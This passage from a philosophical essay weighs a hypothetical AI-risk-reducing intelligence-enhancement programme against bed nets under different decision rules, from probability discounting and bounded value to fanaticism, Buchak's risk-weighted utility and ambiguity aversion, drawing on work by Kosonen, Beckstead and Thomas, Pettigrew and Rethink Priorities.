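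Kosonen argues that a tail discounter would not normally trim extinction, because it falls somewhere in the middle of the possible outcomes. Some futures, full of suffering, would be worse, and many would be better. Even if nothing could be worse than extinction, a tail discounter using Buffon's threshold would trim only a probability of one ten-thousandth from the 50 percent chance of catastrophe in the example. The programme therefore keeps nearly all its value at every hazard rate, and so does a donor's small share of it.

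A tail discounter would instead ignore the best futures, such as those in which people settle other planets, if she thought them unlikely enough. Kosonen calculates that about 12 trillion future lives would remain if humanity stayed on Earth for another 87,000 years, with 11 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years. The programme would then save a life for about $4,500 at a 30 percent hazard rate, slightly less than it costs to save one with bed nets. But the 87,000-year estimate accounts only for natural dangers, and the future will probably be much shorter if humans keep creating new dangers.

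### The asteroid and the donors

Of the three versions, only state discounting gives donors a general reason to ignore their own small chances. Kosonen replies to it with an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Using one costs a little. If there were 50,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, using them all would have a 92 percent chance of saving the Earth. But 1 in 20,000 is below Buffon's threshold, so if every operator followed his rule, nobody would fire and the asteroid would hit.

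A discounter could avoid this by asking whether the operators together have a reasonable chance of success. But donors to existential risk reduction could ask the same question about themselves, and Kosonen thinks that together they have a reasonable chance too. So either discounters can answer the asteroid case and the No Difference Argument fails, or they can't and state discounting looks much less plausible.

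The obvious objection is that each operator controls only her own system, so she cannot choose that everyone fires. If she cares only about the consequences of what she does, it is hard to see why the whole group's chance of success should matter to her. Kosonen suggests several answers. The operator might follow whichever rule would have the best results if everyone accepted it. Or she might treat her own decision as evidence of what similar people will decide, though this helps only if they really are similar.

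Kosonen admits it is unclear who belongs to the group. It might include children, animals or intelligent aliens facing asteroids of their own. Including the aliens could make an operator's duty depend on events in another galaxy, but leaving them out could lead humans and aliens to make the same mistake separately.

Adding up people's chances also works only if the chances are at least partly independent. If a billion people each paid Pascal's mugger, their combined chance of a reward would be no better than one person's, because the mugger either has magical powers or does not.

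For enhancement, the reply helps only when the hazard rate is fairly low, because the donors together have only the programme's chance of success. At a hazard rate of 5 or 10 percent, that chance passes Buffon's threshold, so each donor may give. At 20 percent it is 1 in 280,000, which still fails. A supporter could enlarge the group to include everyone who works on AI risk. If $1 billion of AI safety work has the 1 in 100,000 chance that Greaves and MacAskill suggest, a large enough group would pass any of the thresholds. But then a useless project could also pass by belonging to the group.

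### Preferences that go in circles

State discounting can also make a person's preferences go in circles. Kosonen shows this with a discounter who ignores chances below 2 percent and has three options:

| Option | Chance of AI catastrophe | Lives saved now |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 5% | 2 |
| Mixed AI project | 4% | 1 |
| Pure AI project | 3% | 0 |

She prefers the pure project to bed nets because a 2 percent difference is large enough to count. She prefers bed nets to the mixed project, and the mixed project to the pure one, because she ignores the 1 percent difference and the preferred option saves one more life in each case. Her preferences form a circle, so whatever she chooses, she would rather have something else. Comparing all three at once removes the circle, but then her choice between two projects can depend on a third that she is not going to fund.

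Naive discounters see no difference between nothing and a free ticket with a very small chance of $1 million. Using the ignored chances to break ties solves this problem, but Kosonen finds a case where tie-breaking fails. In it, a discounter ignores chances below 3 percent. One gamble has a 50 percent chance of $10 and a 1 percent chance of $100. The other has a 49 percent chance of $10 and a 2 percent chance of $100. The discounter strikes out the $100 prizes and scales up the remaining probabilities. She then values the first gamble at $5.05 and the second at $5.00, so she picks the first even though the second always pays at least as much.

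Tail discounting avoids both of these problems, but Kosonen says in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that a trader could exploit someone who uses it. Suppose that a discounter with Buffon's threshold will win a lottery ticket if a die lands on 1 or 2, and that the ticket has a 1 in 5,000 chance of an enormous prize. Her overall chance of the prize is 1 in 15,000, so she ignores it and swaps her chance at the ticket for a chance at a penny. If the die then lands on 1 or 2, the ticket would give her a 1 in 5,000 chance, which she doesn't ignore. She will pay to swap back, though she could have had the ticket for nothing by refusing the first swap. She could avoid this by sticking to a plan made at the start, but she would then have to act against her preferences at one of the two steps.

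Barrington objects that people who ignore tiny probabilities also ignore the differences between them. A doctor who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 would have no reason to prefer a vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient to one with a 1 in a million chance. Letting her use these risks to break ties would help, but she would still choose the deadlier vaccine if it were a penny cheaper. Similarly, a donor using Condorcet's threshold would ignore the difference between a programme with a 1 in 280,000 chance of success and one with a 1 in 54 million chance.

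The doctor would get the right answer by setting the threshold between the two risks. But if a third, even safer vaccine arrived, she would have to move the threshold again, and would then see no difference between the first two.

Barrington also considers a man who wants to play the trumpet but has promised not to while his housemate is at home. There is a 1 in 365 chance that the housemate is in, which the man ignores because it falls below his threshold. A rich friend then offers to pay him $1 billion if the housemate is in, provided the man pays a penny if the housemate is out. The man has to refuse because he has counted the chance as zero.

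These objections don't show that people should act on every tiny probability they can think of. A reader of Kosonen's interview recalled believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion, and said that without some form of discounting, the sensible course would have been to try not to move. Discounting may do more good than harm as a rough habit for people who judge small chances badly. The objections are more serious for a donor who has already calculated her chance and wants a reason to ignore it.

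### Putting a limit on value

A donor who dislikes probability thresholds can cap the value at stake instead. If no outcome can count for more than the lives of the eight billion people alive today, the programme saves the equivalent of about 12 million lives in expectation at a 5 percent hazard rate, 2.3 million at 10 percent, 28,000 at 20 percent and 150 at 30 percent. These numbers don't depend on how long humanity might last, so a supporter can no longer strengthen a weak case by assuming a larger future.

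The programme still has value under the limit. Its comparison with bed nets is the same as when only people alive at the time counted. The programme costs far less per life than bed nets at 5 or 10 percent, and more at 20 or 30 percent.

A limit also applies equally to small and large donors. At a 5 percent hazard rate, someone who gives $100,000 to enhancement saves about 1,200 lives in expectation, compared with 20 if she buys bed nets. With Buffon's threshold and state discounting, the value of her gift would be zero.

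Philosophers usually have in mind a gradual limit, where each extra life adds a little less than the one before. One formula is

value of *N* lives = *N* × *L* / (*N* + *L*),

where *L* is the limit. If *L* is eight billion, one life counts as almost exactly one, eight billion lives count as four billion, and no number of lives counts as more than eight billion. The people alive today would then justify only half as much spending as under a sharp cap. A very long future could supply the other half.

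Today's population is an arbitrary cap. With a sharp cap of 10 trillion lives and a long enough future, the programme would roughly match bed nets even at a 30 percent hazard rate. A donor who chooses the cap after seeing the results can get almost any answer.

A respectable argument for some limit is that, as Kosonen notes, a person whose preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory must have bounded utility. But the axioms don't determine where the limit is, and any limit has odd consequences. If value is sharply capped at eight billion lives saved, for example, saving eight billion people for certain is better than a 99.9 percent chance of saving eight trillion.

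Beckstead and Thomas give a stranger example. One coin toss offers 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10 billion happy years is close enough to the cap, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, so the first toss is better.

They also object that the value of helping someone would depend on distant events. More than 100 billion people have probably lived already. If all their good lives counted towards a limit of eight billion, humanity might have reached it long ago, and saving everyone alive today would add nothing. A donor can avoid this problem by counting only the difference she makes, but that approach has other difficulties.

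### Timid, reckless or inconsistent

Thresholds and limits both have odd results, and Beckstead and Thomas prove that every alternative does too. In their opening example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her 10 years but works only 99.9 percent of the time. She accepts, and he offers 100 years, then 1,000, each time multiplying her chance by 99.9 percent. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

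Any view about which tickets are better has to accept at least one of three things:

- *Timidity* means refusing one of the trades. At some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
- *Recklessness* means accepting the final ticket as the best. Any sure good is worth giving up for a tiny enough chance of something vast, so recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism.
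- *Non-transitivity* means preferring each ticket to the one before it without preferring the last to the first.

The proof follows the devil's method, starting from any sure payoff. If timidity is false, there is always a better gamble that offers a larger payoff at a slightly smaller probability. Repeating this step enough times brings the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If preferences are transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, which is recklessness. The argument does not assume that anyone maximises expected value, so changing the decision rule does not avoid the problem.

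People who discount tiny probabilities or cap value are timid. A discounter with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would accept about 9,200 of the devil's trades, because her chance would still be above the threshold. She would then refuse the next trade, which would multiply her prize by ten and lower her chance by another 0.1 percent. She looks reckless as well as timid, since she too will almost certainly die that night.

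*Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that each drop in probability should itself be small enough to discount, because ordinary expected-value reasoning is acceptable for larger drops. But if each drop counts as zero, no trade appears to have a downside, so the discounter needs some other reason to stop trading. If she prefers each ticket to the one before but the first to the last, her preferences are intransitive.

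Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity using a raffle that gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The raffle would plainly be better if a win instead saved 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 lives otherwise. After 1,000 changes of this kind, each multiplying the larger number by ten and taking one life from the smaller, the raffle gives a 9.9 percent chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves no one. If every change was an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first, but a timid theory can imply that it is not.

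Recklessness has its own problems. If value has no limit, the St Petersburg game is worth more than any prize it can give. Someone who had played it would want to exchange their winnings, however large, for another person's unplayed ticket. A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but instead use nearly all their resources to look for an infinite reward that they are almost sure is impossible.

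At a 5 percent hazard rate, a timid donor who caps value at eight billion lives and a reckless donor would both fund the enhancement programme ahead of bed nets. They disagree at 20 or 30 percent, where the case for the programme depends on future generations.

### The defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the reckless answer. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* argues that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that if they all maximise expected value and make enough bets, even the fanatical bets will eventually succeed.

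Kosonen replies that this is true only if the bets are sufficiently independent. In her example, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads will bring an immense number of happy planets, and tails will bring everyone on Earth fifty years of agony. The coin almost never lands heads, but the prize is so large that Pascal accepts, and his descendants keep accepting every fifty years. Satan makes the same offer on other planets, so the universe will almost certainly contain no joy.

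Bets on enhancement are far from independent, because AGI arrives only once. If it comes in year 10, every programme aimed at year 40 fails, however many donors funded. Donors who spread their money over asteroids, pandemics and AI would come closer to the independent bets Wilkinson has in mind.

His other arguments resemble one that Beckstead and Thomas make about distant places. In their example, a faraway galaxy may contain some happy lives, and nothing we do affects this. We can choose between a tiny chance of creating the same number of lives here and a chance a trillion times greater of creating a trillion times as many. The second option seems obviously better. But suppose it succeeds only if the galaxy is inhabited, and the first only if the galaxy is empty. Across the whole universe, the first option then slightly raises the chance that there are any happy lives, while the second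 can greatly raise their number but doesn't change that chance. A timid theory implies that, in some cases of this kind, the second option is no better.

Wilkinson adds that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to make a choice she knows she would reverse if she learned more about ancient India, whatever she learned. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines both arguments and finds that fanatics have similar trouble. A fanatic who owns an unplayed St Petersburg ticket has no reason to swap it for another, but she knows she will want to swap as soon as she sees her winnings, whatever they are.

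Russell also shows that a person who accepts stochastic dominance, a very plausible principle, cannot always ignore distant events. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Ignoring distant events conflicts with the principle only for gambles with infinitely many possible results, so a fanatic can still ignore the distant galaxy in ordinary cases.

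A donor who rejects fanaticism may still find it hard to keep it out of her decisions. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who is unsure which theory of value is right and handles that uncertainty like any other, by expected utility. If she gives any weight to a theory that puts no limit on value, her combined utility has no limit either, and she is reckless.

Suppose a donor is 99 percent confident that value is capped at eight billion lives and 1 percent confident that it has no limit. Suppose also that a present life has the same value under both theories. At a 30 percent hazard rate, the programme would match bed nets if survival led to about 1,000 trillion future lives. If it led to the 10⁵² lives that some writers imagine, the programme would match bed nets even if the donor's confidence that value has no limit were far below 1 percent.

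Beckstead and Thomas accept that this may be a reason not to treat moral uncertainty like other uncertainty. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended the simpler rule of acting on the theory one thinks most likely to be true. Under that rule, the donor would apply her limit of eight billion, and at a 30 percent hazard rate she would buy bed nets.

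## Applying risk-averse rules

A donor who takes even tiny probabilities into account and sets no limit on value may still dislike taking risks. She might fear ending up in a terrible world, spending her money for nothing, or relying on unknown odds. People call all three attitudes risk aversion, but they lead to different conclusions about enhancement. Fear of a terrible world can count in favour of it, while fear of wasting money counts heavily against it.

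### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Expected utility theory weights each outcome by its probability alone. Lara Buchak developed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, in which the weight also depends on how the outcome ranks among the others. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable.

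Buchak's method starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes worth *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃,

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + *p*₃) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂).

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain improvements count for less, so bad outcomes matter more. An even chance of 100 birds is then worth only 25 certain ones. Squaring is fairly strong risk aversion, and an exponent of 1.03 would be enough to make Sheila choose the 49.

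Now let survival be worth 1 and catastrophe 0. If the chance of survival is *p*, its weighted value is *p*². At a 5 percent hazard rate, the enhancement programme adds 0.00155 to *p*, so it gains

(*p* + 0.00155)² − *p*² ≈ 2*p* × 0.00155.

| Chance of survival without the programme | Gain in expected value | Gain with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Weighted cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00155 | 0.00031 | $400 |
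| 50% | 0.00155 | 0.00155 | $80 |
| 90% | 0.00155 | 0.00279 | $45 |

The last column counts only the eight billion people alive at the time. Even the $400 figure compares well with $5,000 for bed nets, which help people whether or not a catastrophe follows decades later.

A risk-averse person values the programme as insurance when survival is likely, because catastrophe is then the rare bad outcome, but gives it little weight when survival is unlikely, because it is then more like a lottery ticket. Someone at MIRI who puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent would therefore have to discount the programme by a factor of five or more. She would probably also raise c, which makes the product larger, but even with c at 0.9 the weighted gain would be little more than a third of that in the middle row.

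The size of the product has almost no effect on this adjustment. A reduction of 1 in 54 million and one donor's share of it get the same multiplier of 2*p*. A person who is averse to bad worlds may have doubts about the programme, but she cannot object to it merely because it is unlikely to succeed.

### Counting only the difference she makes

Many donors apply their caution to the difference they make, not to how the world turns out. The programme makes a difference of 1 with probability 0.00155 and otherwise none. Squaring that probability gives 0.0000024, about 650 times less than the expected value. Although the probabilities, stakes and weighting are unchanged, the weighted cost per life rises from $80 to about $52,000, ten times the cost with bed nets.

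With this approach the penalty does grow as the chance shrinks, so it matters whether donors count the effect of their own gift or of everyone's gifts together. Under a much milder weighting, *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.3, the whole programme costs about $560 per life and easily beats bed nets. But a donor who gives $100,000 has a 1 in 6.5 million chance of averting a catastrophe. Under this weighting, that chance is worth the same as saving 11 lives, while spending the money on bed nets would save 20. Ten thousand such donors would each buy bed nets, even though the same weighting favours the programme if they consider their gifts together.

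Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this kind of caution conflicts with benevolence. They take a purely benevolent person to prefer one act to another exactly when it is better for the world. Their first objection uses a coin toss, in which the numbers show how good the whole world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
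| Act A | 20 | 10 |
| Act B | 10 | 21 |

Imagine that a fair coin determines the results of two acts. Act A leads to a world worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails, and act B to one worth 10 on heads and 21 on tails. B is plainly better, and choosing A would violate stochastic dominance, the principle that also caused trouble for people who ignore distant events. But without either act, the world would be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so A makes a difference of 10 either way, while B makes a difference of 0 on heads and 21 on tails. Someone who squares the probability of making a difference values B at 5.25 and A at 10, so she chooses A. She would choose A unless B offered more than 40 on tails.

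Their second objection concerns people acting together. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life, or a risky project, which has an even chance of saving four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed. Squaring the probabilities, each values the risky project at one life and the safe one at one and a half. Both therefore choose the safe project and together achieve the equivalent of three lives saved, when choosing the risky one would have saved four for certain.

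Benevolent people can also get bad results together if they misjudge each other's plans or cannot communicate. Greaves and colleagues think neither problem explains Rio and Renzo's bad result, because the two know all the relevant facts and only their preferences are at fault.

The same thing can happen to one person. In Pettigrew's earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), Sheila has two trips in the same week. On each she can see 49 species for sure or gamble on seeing 100, and exactly one of the gambles will succeed. If she considers the trips separately, she chooses the safe option both times and sees 98 species, although taking both gambles would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she will plan for them together and take both gambles.

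Greaves and colleagues suggest that people care so much about the difference they themselves make because they want their lives to have meaning, and a sacrifice that almost certainly achieves nothing seems to add none. Monton argues on these grounds that an altruist should not maximise expected value when the chance of success is tiny. Greaves and colleagues find the motive hard to make sense of in people who hoped to find meaning through benevolence, since they would be giving up some benevolence to find that meaning.

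Defenders reply that people can have this worry about someone else's choices too. If a philanthropist takes millions from malnourished children to improve the lives of farmed insects, which she thinks have a 1 percent chance of being able to feel anything, an onlooker with nothing at stake may still call this reckless. People also care about what an act actually causes. They blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than an equally drunk one who gets home safely, so they may reasonably give more credit for a rescue than for a slightly better chance of one.

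A more practical defence is that donors know far more about what their money does than about how good the whole world is, so it makes sense for them to focus on the difference they make. This approach is often sensible, but it fails for acts that do the most good exactly when the world would otherwise be worst, as in the coin toss and in preventing a catastrophe.

*Better difference-making views* tries to repair the approach. One change is to rank each act's possible results before comparing the acts, so that it no longer matters which side of the coin produces which result. Another is to stop using inaction as the baseline. Some of the revised views favour risky bets on the long-term future even more than expected value does, so they would not help a donor who wanted a reason to refuse such bets. Most of the revised views also let a choice between two options depend on whether a third is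 available.

The case against difference-making risk aversion does not show that choosing bed nets over enhancement is a mistake. Neither option, considered alone, stochastically dominates the other, because bed nets are certain to make the world slightly better, while enhancement slightly raises the chance of a much better world. A benevolent person could choose the nets, but she would need a reason other than the fear that her own money might achieve nothing.

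### A future worse than extinction

So far survival has always been good, but some futures might be worse than extinction. Pettigrew uses four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
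| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time. An imaginary charity, the Happy Future Fund, lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other three futures more likely in proportion. Another, the Quiet End Foundation, does the reverse. The expected value of a gift to the Happy Future Fund is about a billion years of happy life.

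Pettigrew then applies Buchak's theory with an exponent of 1.5, at which Sheila would value an even chance of 100 birds about as much as 35 birds for certain. The weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while that of the long miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Since the Happy Future Fund makes both more likely, it does more harm than good on this measure, and the Quiet End Foundation ranks best. With these inputs, the verdict changes at an exponent of about 1.41.

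Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not risk-averse themselves. A mountaineer leads seven others on a rope and has to decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. If she falls, the others will fall with her. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a decision could seriously harm others, the preferences of the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who likes risk may have to choose cautiously on their behalf. Pettigrew does not endorse ending humanity. He expects many readers to decide that one of the premises is wrong, and is himself agnostic about what to conclude.

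The result depends on the probability he assigns to the long happy future, because an exponent above 1 shrinks small probabilities the most. If the miserable future were still a hundred times less likely than the happy one, even squaring would favour the Happy Future Fund when the happy future's chance was above about 1 percent, for example at 10 percent. The result also changes if a flourishing civilisation has value beyond the pleasure people feel, for instance in its art and science. To reverse the result, such goods would need to make the happy future nearly three times as valuable with an exponent of 1.5, or about 900 times as valuable with squaring.

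In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reject each stage of the argument. They see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except perhaps when acting as those people's elected representative or legal proxy. They suggest that the mountaineer should turn back because she should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

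Another difficulty is that our choices affect who future people will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her twenties or a different child in her thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever she chooses, her choice is wrong by the standards of the child she has. This problem applies directly to embryo selection, which determines who is born, and nobody knows whether enhancing intelligence would also change people's attitudes to risk.

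Their last objection is that extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. A donor who fears a miserable future could instead oppose permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. If both approaches reduce the chance of misery equally, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, however risk-averse she is. They also think that nobody could bring about a peaceful, voluntary end to humanity, and that any violent attempt would make a miserable future more likely.

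Yet they find that Buchak's theory can rank people's prospects lower when they gain useful abilities. In their example, civilisations on two planets have a 70 percent chance of both becoming utopias, and otherwise both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet zero, so when probabilities are squared, the gamble on either planet is worth −2, slightly worse than extinction. If humanity dies out now, the other planet still takes the gamble, and the total is −2. If humanity waits, it will still die out, but it first has an even chance of developing a way to prevent that gamble. Waiting ought to be an improvement, but its weighted value is −15.5, because the new middle outcome, worth zero, takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. A donor who valued enhancement for the options it might open could meet the same problem.

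### What a possible backfire does to the verdict

Enhanced people might also cause a catastrophe, for example by helping to build AGI sooner. Buchak's theory adds no extra penalty for this when the only possible outcomes are survival and catastrophe. The weighted value rises whenever the overall chance of survival rises, so it depends only on whether enhanced people are more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. The forecaster who was unsure whether m was 0.2 or −0.2, and whose average was 0.04, would still prefer a free programme to doing nothing.

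She would reach a different verdict if she were risk-averse about the difference she makes. Take the case where enhanced people rescue 35 percent of doomed worlds and ruin 15 percent of safe ones. At a 5 percent hazard rate, the programme has a 1 in 370 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 860 chance of causing one. If *g* is the chance of preventing one and *b* the chance of causing one, squaring gives the programme a value of

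−1 + (1 − *b*)² + *g*² ≈ *g*² − 2*b*.

The small chance of doing good shrinks to about 1 in 136,000, while the chance of doing harm counts double, so the programme is much worse than doing nothing. To break even, it would have to be about 740 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. Hardly any attempt to influence the distant future could meet that standard, and the required ratio rises as a donor's share of the cost falls. For someone paying a ten-thousandth of the cost, it would be over seven million.

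Risk aversion is a serious objection to enhancement only if some survivors might be worse off than if humanity had died out. Pettigrew suggests that a small oligarchy might enslave everyone else, and a few enhanced people who controlled a powerful AI could become such an oligarchy. Let a good future count as 1, extinction as 0 and a miserable future as −1, and assume that misery is otherwise very unlikely. By expected value, preventing extinction is worthwhile if fewer than half of the rescued worlds turn out miserable. Under the squaring rule, the limit is one third if the chance of a good future is 50 percent, and one in eleven if it is 10 percent. To favor enhancement, a risk-averse pessimist about AI would therefore need to be fairly sure that enhanced people would use their power well.

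### When nobody knows the odds

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of poorly known probabilities. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people offered a prize for drawing a particular colour prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour it is. They have no reason to think the second urn gives them a worse chance, so their preference is hard to reconcile with expected utility.

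One common model calculates an option's expected value under every probability a person takes seriously, then takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. A very ambiguity-averse person puts nearly all the weight on the worst. For enhancement, the earlier ranges for c, s and m give a product between 1 in 390,000 and 1 in 72 at a 5 percent hazard rate. With 75 percent of the weight on the worst case, the weighted product is about 1 in 290. This is higher than the standard example's 1 in 650 because the best case is so far above that figure. Only someone who gave the worst case almost all the weight would prefer bed nets.

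Those ranges leave out the possibility that enhancement does net harm. If m could be anything from −0.2 to 0.5 and the other factors stay fixed, someone who puts 75 percent of the weight on the worst case acts as though m were −0.025 and rejects the programme. She would accept it if that weight were below about 71 percent. Because the evidence for m is weaker than for any other factor, an ambiguity-averse donor's verdict depends on whether she considers a negative value a serious possibility.

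This calculation again concerns the difference the programme makes. A donor might instead dislike ambiguity about how the world will turn out, and judge the programme by what it would do if her most pessimistic forecast were right. The programme looks better if she is pessimistic because AGI might be very likely to end in catastrophe, since there is then more to prevent. But if her pessimism comes from the possibility that AGI will arrive within three years, the programme does almost nothing. Greaves and colleagues point out that the risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and see no particular reason why trying to reduce the risk should make it more ambiguous.

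They also show that people who are averse to ambiguity about the difference they each make can do worse as a group. Suppose one ball is drawn from each urn, and two people each choose an urn. One saves lives if the ball from her urn is black, the other if the ball from hers is red. A win saves ten lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to save more than ten lives if both choose the unknown urn. But if each is sufficiently averse to ambiguity about her own impact, both choose the known urn and save only ten.

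### How causes compare under different rules

Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, from Rethink Priorities, applied several of these rules to real and hypothetical charities. Duffy modelled spending on global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. She compared two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The cautious one was more likely to have an effect and less likely to do harm, while the risky one had a higher expected value. She also varied how long the benefit of averting a catastrophe would last, from 100 to 1,000 years in one version and from 10,000 to 100,000 years in another.

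The table gives some of her results, using the longer period for the two existential risk projects. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 spent, and each further point means ten times as much. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Because the units can change with the rule, scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to bad worlds | Averse to bad worlds and strongly to ambiguity | Averse to making no difference or doing harm |
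|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Cautious existential risk project | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Campaigns to free hens from cages | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bed nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Enhancement resembles the risky project because it has a small chance of an enormous benefit and might do harm. The risky project scores well if the donor is averse only to bad worlds, but its score falls below zero if she is also strongly averse to ambiguity. The cautious project's score stays the same, so such a donor might support work on AI risk but refuse to fund enhancement.

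Even mild aversion to making no difference counts against both. Consider someone who would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3 percent chance of saving 1,000, although 1 percent would be enough by expected value. Rethink Priorities finds that she should not fund any of the existential risk projects in the study. Her attitude corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3, at which the enhancement programme as a whole beat bed nets, but that comparison left out the chance of harm. If enhanced people rescue 35 percent of doomed worlds and ruin 15 percent of safe ones, she too would consider the programme worse than doing nothing.

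The verdict also depends on what counts as a difference. In the last column, a project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Rethink Priorities also tried counting a reduction in the probability of catastrophe as a difference in itself. On that view, a donor who was sure that enhancement lowered the risk by 1 in 650 would be sure of making a difference and would have only ambiguity to worry about. The risky project then scores 3 with mild ambiguity aversion and −5 with strong, while the cautious one scores 4 with either.

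Many of the inputs are guesses, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges. If the benefit lasts only 100 to 1,000 years, the expected-value score of each existential risk project falls by two points, and the risky project ties with the hen campaigns. The hen campaigns' score depends on how much a hen can suffer compared with a human, for which Duffy used a range of 2 to 100 percent. The study covers small sums spent at one time, so it cannot show how a donor should divide a large budget or what would happen as each cause received more money. Its simplified model of existential risk also leaves out futures full of suffering, the outcome that made a risk-averse rule favour extinction in Pettigrew's argument.
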